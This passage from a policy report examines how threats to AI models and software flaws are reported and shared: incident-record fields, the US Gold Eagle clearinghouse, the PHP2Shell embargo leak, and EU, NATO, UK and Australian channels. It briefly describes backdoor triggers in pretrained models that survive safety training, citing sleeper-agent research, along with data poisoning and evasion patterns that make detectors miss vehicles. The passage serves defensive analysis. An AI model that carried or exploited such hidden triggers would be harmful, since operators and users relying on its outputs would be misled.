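| Who may read it | Cleared staff who need it | STIX, marking |

"None" means the standards have no dedicated field. The sender could put the information in a free-text description, which a person could read. But software could not reliably use that description to find every report about models descended from public model C. The version number fits only because STIX has a field for ordinary software versions. MITRE's incident scheme includes the affected AI components, so it is the most natural place to add the missing fields.

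The missing fields matter most for diagnosis. The matching fingerprint shows that nobody replaced the model after release, but the satellite would behave the same way if somebody had planted the pattern in the training data. An engineer needs the history of the data to tell the two attacks apart before choosing a repair, because retraining on poisoned data would probably reproduce the fault. The sensor conditions matter because a pattern that works from one height may be much weaker from another, as the car-roof experiments showed.

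### From secret to public

The first version of this record would probably be secret, because it would show which area the satellite was watching and how to hide from the satellite. Officials could then write a version for a restricted group, perhaps under the AMBER label of the Traffic Light Protocol, and another for the public.

| Version | What remains | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
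| Secret | Every field, the location and any intelligence about who made the pattern | Repeat the test, retrain the model and look for the pattern elsewhere |
| Restricted | Public model C, the type of failure, approximate sensor conditions, the workaround and a contact who holds the test images | Find out whether its own model descends from C and ask for a test |
| Public | A warning that attackers may make onboard filters discard usable pictures, and the workaround | Check a sample of discarded pictures |

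The restricted version includes a contact because the test images show how to carry out the attack. Instead of sending them out, the Space ISAC or a government laboratory could run the test on a member's model and report only whether the model failed. Many companies would refuse to hand over their models, so the laboratory might have to run the test on the company's premises.

The public version is useful to operators of any model. They can check a sample of discarded pictures, and might also catch faults that no attacker caused. But they cannot tell whether their own model has the weakness, and a small satellite with little transmission time may not be able to spare 2% of it to send pictures of suspected clouds.

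Civilian users lose the most when the name of public model C is removed. A mapping company that uses a related model would want that name more than anything else in the record. Officials could release the name once the satellite's operator has installed a fix, as software makers do with ordinary flaws, but the delay would leave the mapping company exposed for weeks or months.

STIX lets senders mark individual fields, so software could produce the shorter versions from the full one. A trained official would still have to check them, because fields that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together. All three versions should carry the same reference number if that is safe, because otherwise an analyst who receives two of them may count the same attack twice.

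### What the catalogues miss

Some entries in ATLAS describe attacks that no enemy has carried out. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the catalogue as a mix of observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. This is more accurate than CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as real attacks on real systems, since Microsoft staged the attack in CyberDefenders' leading example on itself. To help show the difference, MITRE has included a maturity level for techniques in its data since September 2025. The lowest level, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in research. A drone maker with money for only two defences can now see which attacks have also worked outside the laboratory.

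SPARTA has even fewer real cases to draw on. Poirier's count for 2025 included no attack on a satellite in orbit, and SPARTA's developers gather unclassified research from universities and research centres. Its entries on spacecraft are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what attackers usually do. They are still useful to someone designing a satellite that will fly for ten years, who has to plan for attacks before any have occurred.

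The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than looking ahead. It also finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of attacks that combine several kinds of input and of systems in which agents work together. *Securing AI Systems* lists other attacks that ATLAS lacked in mid-2025, including theft of a company's prompts and malicious retraining of a finished model. MITRE has since added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, so some of these gaps may have closed. Military cases are likely to stay underrepresented because the victims rarely publish them.

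Updates used to be infrequent. MITRE's archive shows three in 2024, with seven months between the second and the third. A monthly schedule is fast enough to track attackers' methods, but defenders need an automatic feed, such as one delivered over TAXII, for short-lived threats like the tampered LiteLLM packages.

Vague records are harder to fix, because each extra compulsory field gives busy engineers another reason not to report. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. Most of its fields are optional, and most reports contain only basic details such as a title, a date and who was harmed. Contributors seldom fill in the fields for the technical cause. The AI Vulnerability Database, which has a more detailed scheme for classifying flaws, listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

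A two-stage form might work better. On the first day, the satellite's operator could send only the dates, the effect and the model's version, which it already knows. It could add the model's origin, the sensor conditions and the test a few weeks later, once its engineers have worked out what the pattern did.

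## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

AI models now find flaws in ordinary software faster than the people responsible for it can check and fix them. In July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to receive these findings, remove duplicates and pass the serious ones to whoever can write a fix. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in computer code, including the code around an AI model, such as the libraries on a training server or the program that opens a satellite's pictures on the ground.

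### More flaws than people can fix

Much of this code is open source, so anyone may read and reuse it, and volunteers often maintain it. The same library can end up in a hospital's booking system, an aircraft maker's design tools and a satellite ground station. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and CISA and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* mentions that case and notes that few software makers document which open-source code they use. An air force may therefore not know that a product it has bought contains a newly discovered flaw.

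AI first made the problem worse by producing false alarms. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes an experienced researcher who expected to stop sending original work to some companies' reward programmes, because the companies could not distinguish him from people with no credibility. By August false alarms had become less of a problem. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become much better at using models such as Anthropic's Mythos. But real flaws take more work than false alarms, because somebody has to write, test and distribute a fix for each.

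The CVE Program, which gives each flaw its public CVE number, held a forum on the subject on 30 July. Participants said that AI was adding work at every stage, from the first check of a report to the repair (CVE Program, 2026). They also stressed that more known flaws do not automatically mean more risk, because much depends on whether an attacker can reach and use a flaw. The same flaw is far more urgent in a ground station's internet-facing booking system than on a test bench with no outside connection.

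Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches arrived an average of seven days after such attacks.

### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA.

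The clearinghouse must coordinate searches for software flaws so that teams do not duplicate work. It must also discover and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a coordination effort that does not direct companies to fix anything.

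In separate clauses on military systems, the order directed the Pentagon and the committee that sets security policy for national security systems to make cyber defence a priority within the same 30 days. These clauses did not specify any measures or mention the clearinghouse. A flaw in a combat drone's own code would therefore probably stay between the air force and its contractor, but a flaw in an open-source library aboard the drone could go through Gold Eagle.

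The administration announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse used existing authorities and resources and had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. Officials did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic has said it would join, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

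Gold Eagle feeds into an older practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's owner privately, and the two agree on a date to publish the flaw and its fix together. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for the agency, the owner and the finder to publish simultaneously, so that users learn about the danger and what to do about it at the same time.

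In a hypothetical example, a researcher's AI tool finds a flaw in a free library that opens image files. The flaw allows a specially made picture to make the library run an attacker's program. A drone contractor's training server, a satellite ground station and a bank all use the library.

| Stage | What happens | The image library |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Gold Eagle's software takes in AI-assisted reports in bulk | Twelve people report the flaw in one week |
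| Removing duplicates | Software and analysts compare the reports with one another and with known flaws | Twelve reports become one |
| Validation | Somebody confirms that the flaw is real | A test picture makes the library run a harmless program |
| Ranking | Officials and engineers decide what to fix first | High, because many important systems open strangers' pictures |
| Notice | An analyst puts the finder in touch with the owner | The library's two volunteers hear of the flaw |
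| Patch | The owner writes a fix, and everyone publishes on the agreed day | The contractor, ground station and bank each install it |

The stages come from several public descriptions and may overlap in practice. CISA presented the software for the first three in August. According to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the agency's requirements then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform where finders, owners and analysts exchange messages. The procedure for such cases is older than Gold Eagle. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Open Charge Alliance, 2026), a set of slides from April, describes how analysts check that a flaw is new, open a case, connect the two sides and ask the owner to validate the claim. If necessary, a laboratory assesses the technical impact.

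*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's instruction to "continue to use VINCE" rather than Gold Eagle for traditional disclosure. Victims of an attack should use the existing incident channels, so the company whose tank pictures an intruder relabelled should report the attack there.

The system has changed since the launch. On 17 September CISA began taking new reports through VINCE-NT, which its own staff manage, instead of VINCE, which was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It planned to transfer active cases over the following weeks. The new platform has better support for cases with many parties and produces more statistics on how cases progress, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). CISA also planned to end its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September, after telling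 federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026). A small satellite company that relied on the bulletin would need another source.

In August, Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, asked for a baseline to measure Gold Eagle against, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". In October, in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), CISA's Chris Butera was still describing how the programme coordinates the search for flaws. As of early December, there were no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many had led to a patch, or how long that took.

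### The sceptics and the officials

It is unclear who runs Gold Eagle day to day. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury manages it, while Wiley's lawyers list the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. SC Media noted in July that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. The Treasury is involved because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacks the trust that researchers and software owners have built over decades with CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, and the working relationships they have with CISA. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, would rather restaff CISA, the agency Congress gave this job.

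CISA replied in its August fact sheet that it helps run the clearinghouse. Its takeover of the reporting platform in September makes this claim more convincing, and most people who report a flaw will probably never deal with the Treasury. The uncertainty matters more when agencies disagree. Officials have not said who would decide if, for example, CISA wanted to publish a fix at once and the Pentagon wanted a week to protect its ground stations.

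Critics also worry about collecting unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris called such a store "a juicy target for adversaries", because a thief could get from one database what they would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand software projects to find. At the launch, a senior official told reporters that administrators were building a way to share information about flaws with those who need it without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is unclear whether that system is finished or how it works.

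Hackers broke into the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November, and the bureau took systems offline, according to *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nobody has reported a link to Gold Eagle, which receives reports through a different agency's platform. Even so, software owners might consider the break-in when deciding whether to tell a Treasury programme about an unpatched flaw. Contractors can limit the damage if reports are stolen by reporting a flaw in a shared library without naming the aircraft that uses it.

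The NSA's role raises a related concern, because the agency could use unpatched flaws for spying. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers or keep them for its own use. Officials have not publicly explained how that process applies to flaws that outsiders report to Gold Eagle. A clear promise never to use those reports for spying would probably do a lot to reassure foreign software maintainers.

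The third complaint is that Gold Eagle duplicates existing work. The CVE list and the government's National Vulnerability Database already catalogue flaws. The Linux Foundation has created Akrites to coordinate repairs of open-source software, Chainguard and its partners run Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the need for a separate clearinghouse was unclear. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse encourages groupthink and gives officials a view into companies' private algorithms. It argues instead for disclosure led by the AI industry, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave outside organisations direct access to Mythos.

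CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts. This is a fair response to the point about catalogues, because a CVE number identifies a flaw but does not get anyone to repair it. It is less convincing on the industry schemes, which do much the same work as Gold Eagle. Moussouris also doubts that a voluntary programme can stop duplicate scanning, since researchers outside it will search whatever they like. She thinks coordinating the government's own searches is more realistic. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until there is one, two schemes could set different publication dates for the same flaw.

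The staff shortage may be the hardest problem to solve. In August Moussouris warned that CERT/CC did not have the funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more money, submissions could wait weeks or months. VINCE-NT gives more of the work to CISA's own disclosure team, but CISA is also short of staff after the cuts. An opinion piece in CyberScoop warned in July that the clearinghouse could end up like a committee that collects information and then stalls at the hard part.

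Officials told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers would triage flaws and fix them. Volunteers who maintain software need this help because every accurate report gives them more work. The officials did not say how many engineers there were. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen has called for "ruthless prioritization", which makes sense with few staff but means leaving some real flaws unrepaired. Flaws in a library that only a few satellite operators use could easily be given low priority, even if the library controls their antennas.

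Companies also want to know what protects them if they report flaws. Shane Barney, a former government security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail on these protections, and that companies may hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, and a senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Wiley suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the law lapsed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says it was unclear how companies would join.

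### The October 2026 PHP leak

In October, an embargo failed badly on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers had found the flaws during audits that used AI models. The worse one let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. It is unclear whether either report went through Gold Eagle, but any clearinghouse that warns many parties before a fix is public risks a similar failure.

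The embargo was due to end on Thursday 22 October at 11 a.m. in New York. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how it broke that Tuesday. An anonymous post about the flaws appeared on a technology forum and soon vanished, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of an attack tool called PHP2Shell also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws and posted their CVE numbers. PHP's developers released the fixes on Wednesday, a day early.

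Chainguard had shipped fixes to its own customers before the embargo ended. Lorenc, its chief executive, said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports do not hold up. Releasing a fix early can reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Chainguard also leads one of the industry's own coordination schemes, so early release is a problem for industry as well as governments.

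Accounts conflict on when the attacks began. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. Daubois, writing on 21 October, mentions that the internet company Cloudflare reported early attacks that morning, after the leak.

The leak caused disruption anyway. Some European governments took websites offline, according to *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* (Cerrudo, 2026). In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. A low number of successful attacks would not settle the question, because the rush to patch could have prevented others.

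Bad information was another problem. Daubois says the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details administrators needed to decide what to do. People kept recommending one setting as the remedy, while nobody mentioned the temporary protection that worked. Such rumours are more dangerous for a satellite operator that needs weeks to patch than for a company that can patch in an hour and ignore them once the fix is out. The operator has to rely on a temporary measure during those weeks, and the wrong one could leave it exposed throughout.

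The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by telling the software's owner first, the operators of the most exposed systems a few days before release, and other users on the day of release.

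Secrecy would not have solved an older problem. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 but that work on a fix had stalled. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for the language's security. Another report of the same flaw in 2025 would have achieved little without an engineer to fix it.

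### Patching aircraft and satellites

Publishing a patch protects those who can install it quickly, but it also shows attackers where to look, which endangers everyone else. Aircraft and satellites usually cannot be patched quickly. The difficulties below follow from how armed forces and operators generally manage such systems, and public descriptions of Gold Eagle do not cover them in detail.

An air force approves an aircraft to fly with a particular combination of hardware and software. If engineers change code that could affect flight, they have to show that the aircraft is still safe, usually with laboratory tests and sometimes with flight tests. This can take months, while a bank might install the same patch overnight. The delay may be shorter for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft because its common architecture separates the mission software from the airframe. In principle, engineers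 could replace a faulty library in the mission software without retesting the flight controls, but they would still need to test how the aircraft behaves on its missions.

Military aircraft and satellites can also stay in service long after support for their software ends. The US Air Force plans to fly B-52 bombers, last built in 1962, into the 2050s, and a large communications satellite typically works for about 15 years. Volunteers may support a version of a software library for only two or three years. When a flaw turns up later, the patch may not fit the old version aboard the aircraft, and the engineers who understood that version may have left. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could help by telling others when a user has written a patch for an unsupported version. Military contractors could benefit from such patches, but only if the armed forces have kept a list of the libraries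 in each aircraft.

Operators can reach a satellite only through its radio link. A satellite in low orbit is in view of one ground station for roughly ten minutes per pass. At 256 kilobits per second, a plausible upload speed for a small satellite, a 100-megabyte model would take about 52 minutes, or six passes, and those passes also have to carry ordinary commands. Operators can save time by sending only the parts that changed. But even a partial update could disable the satellite if it is faulty, and operators can't ship replacement hardware as Viasat did with its modems. A careful operator would first test the patch on a copy of the satellite's computer and keep the old software aboard as a backup.

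Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse could help operators of specialised industrial systems reduce the risk in other ways when they cannot patch. Until the image library is patched, the contractor could stop its training server from opening pictures from outside, and the ground station could convert incoming files on an isolated computer. The drone may be in less danger because it opens pictures from its own camera, so an attacker would find it hard to insert a malicious file. A useful warning would therefore describe how an attacker reaches the flaw, as well as naming the library and the fixed version.

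Flaws in a trained model are even harder to fix. If a developer builds on a pretrained model that contains a hidden trigger, retraining on clean data may not remove it. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planted such triggers in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. To counter evasion attacks, developers can train a detector on pictures of a known roof pattern, but an attacker can print a different one, and the retrained detector may do worse on ordinary vehicles.

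Gold Eagle may not accept a report of such a flaw. The order refers to software vulnerabilities, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* uses the 2015 law's definition of a vulnerability, which probably doesn't cover a detector that misses trucks. There is also no patch to distribute in the usual sense. The model's supplier could send a retrained version, but each air force that uses the model would have to test it with its own sensors before trusting it, and might find the old version safer for some missions.

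Poireault notes that VINCE-NT now refers to a "component" and its "supplier" where CISA used to write "product" and "vendor". This change could make such reports easier to file, because the new terms fit a recognition model that one company sells to several aircraft makers. CISA could accept the model as a component but would need analysts who understand trained models.

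## Sharing between allies: the European Union, NATO, the United Kingdom and Australia

A recognition model that one company sells to several aircraft makers can end up in several countries' air forces. Air forces may also fly the same aircraft, such as the Eurofighter, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together and other countries also use. If one air force finds a flaw in a part they all use, the others need to know, but each government controls what information leaves the country.

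### How a warning crosses a border

Under NATO and EU rules, a government that receives a classified report from an ally may not pass it to a third country without the consent of the originator, the government that wrote it. This makes governments more willing to share, because they can decide who else reads their reports, but a warning meant for four countries may need several rounds of requests for consent.

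Officials reserve some documents for their own nationals. The American marking is NOFORN, for "not releasable to foreign nationals", and the Australian one is AUSTEO, for "Australian Eyes Only". Other markings list the countries that may read a document. Officials can often remove the restricted paragraphs and release the rest, but in a report on an AI model, the restricted paragraph may be the one that identifies the model.

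The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US export controls on weapons, usually require a company to get a licence before sending even unclassified technical data about a military aircraft abroad. Engineers can normally send an ally a malicious web address without a licence, because it contains no information about how an aircraft works. But test images, with the sensor settings at which a drone's detector fails, could well count as technical data. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved companies in Australia and the United Kingdom exchange many military items without a licence, but some technologies still need one.

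Pairs of governments also sign security agreements, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets to a similar standard and often to recognise the other's security clearances. These agreements allow the governments to share secrets but don't require them to.

Suppose a Spanish unit finds that its drone's detector misses vehicles with a certain roof pattern. A German company built the drone, an American company trained the detector, and Australia flies the same type of drone.

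| Who needs to know | What somebody must settle first |
|---|---|
| German drone maker | Whether its engineers have clearances that Spain recognises |
| American model supplier | The same, and whether Spanish export rules let the test images leave |
| Australian air force | Whether another ally supplied part of the report and must consent |
| All three air forces, once a fix exists | Whether the American supplier needs a licence to explain the fix |

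In a promotional text in Army Technology, the defence contractor Leidos blames restrictive regulation, caution and overclassification for slow sharing under AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends secure shared computer systems in which approved people from government, industry and universities work on the same data without sending copies. This would suit AI, because a British engineer could run test images against an American model without either leaving the shared system. But Leidos works in this market, and access under its proposal would still depend partly on nationality.

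These controls don't apply to public advice, which helps explain why allied agencies sign so much of it together. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence agency, lists a joint statement on AI and cyber risk from June 2026.

### The EU Space ISAC

The European Commission and EUSPA, the EU's space agency, launched the EU Space ISAC on 24 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Launch of new EU Space Information Sharing and Analysis Centre*. EUSPA's *EU Space Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (ISAC) holds inaugural Board Meeting* reports that they co-chaired its first board meeting, with 12 founding companies.

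The EU Space ISAC's *Terms of Reference* (2024), its founding rules, allow a private company to join only if it is based and managed in the EU or Norway and nobody from outside them controls it. The company's representatives must be EU or Norwegian citizens. National response teams, space agencies and universities can join as public partners.

These conditions protect European companies' secrets but exclude some of the companies that know most about attacks in Europe. Viasat, an American company, could not have joined, although the management servers that the KA-SAT attackers used were in Italy. Eutelsat, the French company whose subsidiary ran the ground equipment, probably could have joined.

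Members may exchange only unclassified information. They label it under the Traffic Light Protocol, remove names as far as possible, and may not reveal who said what at a meeting. Before exchanging incident reports, they must agree on how to rate the reports' timeliness, relevance and context, and whether anyone can act on them. A recipient may never remove a company's marking from a document, so a company that wants to stay anonymous has to send a version without the marking.

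By default, a working group's results go only to the group's members, the Commission and EUSPA. If a group on satellite software studied a flaw in an image model, a company in a different group might not hear of it. The centre does not respond to incidents, and its rules do not offer the kind of protection from lawsuits that the US 2015 Act provides. The rules also include a reminder that EU competition law still applies, and they forbid members to discuss prices or bids.

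About 50 members of the EU Space ISAC met in Prague in mid-June 2026, according to EUSPA's *EU Space ISAC meeting strengthens shared cyber resilience*. They discussed a roadmap for 2026–2027, took part in an exercise and heard how the Aviation ISAC works. The deputy commander of the French Space Command described military threats to satellites. His command has an agreement with the US Space ISAC, so in principle it could pass warnings between the two centres if the sender's label permitted sharing.

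The meeting also made the centre a legal entity and transferred custody of it from the EU institutions to industry. Under the 2024 rules, the Commission and EUSPA shared a single vote on the board but could veto decisions on strategy and membership. It is unclear how much of that power they have kept. As a legal entity, the centre could hire its own analysts, which it would need to run a watch centre like the American one. In April the Commission proposed giving EUSPA a separate founding law and renaming it the European Union Space Services Agency, according to Gleiss Lutz's *More responsibilities, a bigger budget, and a new name*.

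EUSPA expects the centre's early warnings to become more timely, but its account of the meeting doesn't give the number of alerts or any details of the roadmap's projects. Neither that account nor the founding rules mentions AI, though the rules are broad enough for members to set up a working group on it.

### Reports that EU law requires

Companies join the EU Space ISAC voluntarily, but many must also report serious incidents to the authorities. EUSPA's *EU Space ISAC* describes the centre as aligned with NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. Civil aviation has a second set of duties, Part-IS, which took effect in stages in October 2025 and February 2026.

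| | NIS2 | Part-IS |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Mostly medium and large organisations, including operators of satellite ground infrastructure and aircraft manufacturers | Aircraft designers and makers, airlines, maintenance companies, airports and others under EU aviation rules |
| What they must report | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Incidents and vulnerabilities that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety |
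| Deadlines | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later | A notice as soon as the company knows, and a report within 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The national response team or authority | The aviation authority and, where relevant, whoever designed the affected part |
| Military exemption | Defence bodies are exempt, and governments may also exempt companies for their defence work | Aircraft are exempt while on military service |

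Because of the exemptions, a company that does both civil and military work may have to report some flaws under EU rules but not others. Airbus builds military tankers from its A330 airliner. If a flaw in software used on both aircraft endangered the airliner, Airbus would have to report it under Part-IS. If the flaw were only in the tanker's refuelling equipment, Part-IS would not apply, and any duty to report would come from the customer's contract or national law. Each EU country also writes NIS2 into its own law, so a supplier exempt in one country may have to report in another.

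Neither set of duties is specific to AI. Under NIS2, an incident includes any event that compromises the integrity of stored data, so an intruder relabelling a satellite company's training pictures would count as one. The company would have to report it only if the consequences were serious enough. If the forty-person labelling company were in Europe, it would probably have no duties under NIS2, which generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue.

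Part-IS fits AI models somewhat better, because its reporting duty depends on the danger to an aircraft and covers vulnerabilities as well as attacks. Suppose an airliner used a camera and a trained model to find the runway, and a researcher showed that painted marks could make the model miss it. The manufacturer could hardly treat this as harmless just because nobody had entered a network. The requirement to tell the part's designer also helps, since the designer may be the only company that can retrain the model. An air force that found the same weakness in a military drone would have no duty under EU law to report it.

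The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes AI that is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### NATO's industry partnership and malware platform

NATO presented its Industry Cyber Partnership to 1,500 industry leaders and policymakers in Mons, Belgium, in September 2014 (NATO, 2014). The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's networks, signs a separate agreement with each company. Shephard Media's *NCI signs new cyber sharing agreement* reports that the ninth was with the American security company FireEye. Under that agreement, the two would quickly exchange unclassified technical information, which the agency would feed into its round-the-clock monitoring. By October 2019 the partnership had 23 companies, according to NCIA's *Three NATO Industry Cyber Partnership agreements signed at NIAS'19* (2019).

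NCIA's *NATO Industry Cyber Partnership* describes an exchange of indicators, remedies and good practice. The agency also encourages partners to report break-ins and help assess the damage. Companies must come from a NATO country and show that they can contribute a "balanced share" of information. A large security company with millions of customers can easily do this, but a start-up that trains a drone's navigation model may have nothing to share until it is attacked.

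NATO's malware-sharing platform began as a Belgian project. NATO's *Sharing malware information to defeat cyber attacks* (2013) explains that members can share a malicious program's technical traits without revealing details of the attack. If Belgium uploads the fingerprint of a program it found on a ministry's server, Norway can search its own computers for the same file without learning which ministry was attacked. According to Inside Defense, NATO created a version for industry at the end of 2016. AFCEA reports that the EU's response team and some partner nations can also use the alliance's platform. The data the EU team sees there is unclassified.

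Members could use the platform in the same way to share the fingerprint of a tampered model file. But a warning about an evasion attack consists almost entirely of details the platform was designed to leave out. An air force that learned only that a detector had failed could not act on the warning, because it would have no file to search for.

In August 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency announced plans to buy a new platform for analysing cyber threats, at about €5.1 million (*Cyber Threat Intelligence Analytics Project*, 2025). The agency expected to award the contract in March 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In May 2026 NATO announced non-commercial partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak security company ESET, which cover information sharing, good practice and joint activities (NATO, 2026). The Next Web's *NATO just formalised cybersecurity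 partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, and ESET* (2026) calls the announcement "deliberately vague on operational specifics". A satellite operator could not tell from the announcement whether a warning that Microsoft gave NATO would reach them.

At a conference with industry on 18 November 2026, NATO's senior cyber official, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, called for realistic information-sharing exercises. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that he also spoke of using AI securely and being able to withstand its disruption. NATO has not announced a procedure for reporting attacks on AI models or published figures on how many attacks the partnership or the platform has helped to stop.

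### Britain: contract reports, briefings and a laboratory

The Ministry of Defence's standard cyber clause, DEFCON 658, requires British defence suppliers to report a suspected incident to the ministry immediately, a duty similar to that of American contractors. Like the American clause, it protects government information on suppliers' systems and was not written for attacks on AI models.

The trade association ADS, which represents British aerospace, defence, security and space companies, has added monthly threat briefings. It described them in an article prompted partly by the attack on Collins Aerospace, whose check-in software failed at Heathrow, Berlin and Brussels airports in 2025. Collins also writes mission software for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. There is no public sign that the attack affected that work, but a military customer would have wanted to know quickly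 whether it had. Like Orbital Watch's quarterly reports, monthly briefings are better for sharing attackers' methods than the addresses they use. ADS connects AI with both attack and defence but describes no procedure for reporting attacks on AI.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the only one of these European and NATO arrangements created to protect AI. The government announced it at a NATO conference in November 2024 and invited allies to work with it, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*. Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, puts its initial government funding at more than £8 million. Its partners are the innovation company Plexal, the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast.

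LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the partners' roles. Oxford studies AI supply chains and other subjects, the Turing Institute runs research for national security, and Plexal brings in companies. A company with an AI security problem can send the laboratory a short description of its system, data set or scenario, and the staff decide whether the problem suits a joint project.

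LASR's first programme, in 2025, helped small British companies test their AI security products, according to LASR (2024). In March 2026 LASR invited proposals on supply-chain security, including the hidden risks of pretrained models. That research could help the maker of an onboard cloud filter built from a public model.

But the laboratory is a research programme, and nobody has to report an attack to it or wait for its warnings. It could work out why a drone's detector fails, which the malware platform cannot do, but the air forces that use the detector would have to learn the result through another channel. It is unclear how many flaws its researchers have found in systems in use, or whether they have told foreign operators about any.

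### Australia's limits on what government may do with a report

A company that asks the government for help during a cyberattack may fear that a regulator will use what it discloses against it. Australia addressed this fear with the *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024*. Since 30 November 2024, the Act has restricted how the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and anyone ASD shares the information with, may use what a victim volunteers.

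They may use it to help the victim, warn others, advise ministers and support the intelligence agencies, but not to investigate or take enforcement action over a civil or regulatory breach by the company that reported. Police can use it to investigate a crime, but prosecutors cannot present the government's copy as evidence against the company. Courts cannot compel ASD staff to testify about it, except at a coroner's inquiry. A company that gives ASD a document can still claim legal privilege over it.

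The Australian protection does not cover reports that another law requires, or facts that are already public. A regulator can also demand the same facts directly from the company, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out in its guidance. Unlike the US 2015 Act, the Australian rule does not protect a company that warns a competitor. But it has no expiry date, so companies' lawyers don't need to check every few months whether it still applies.

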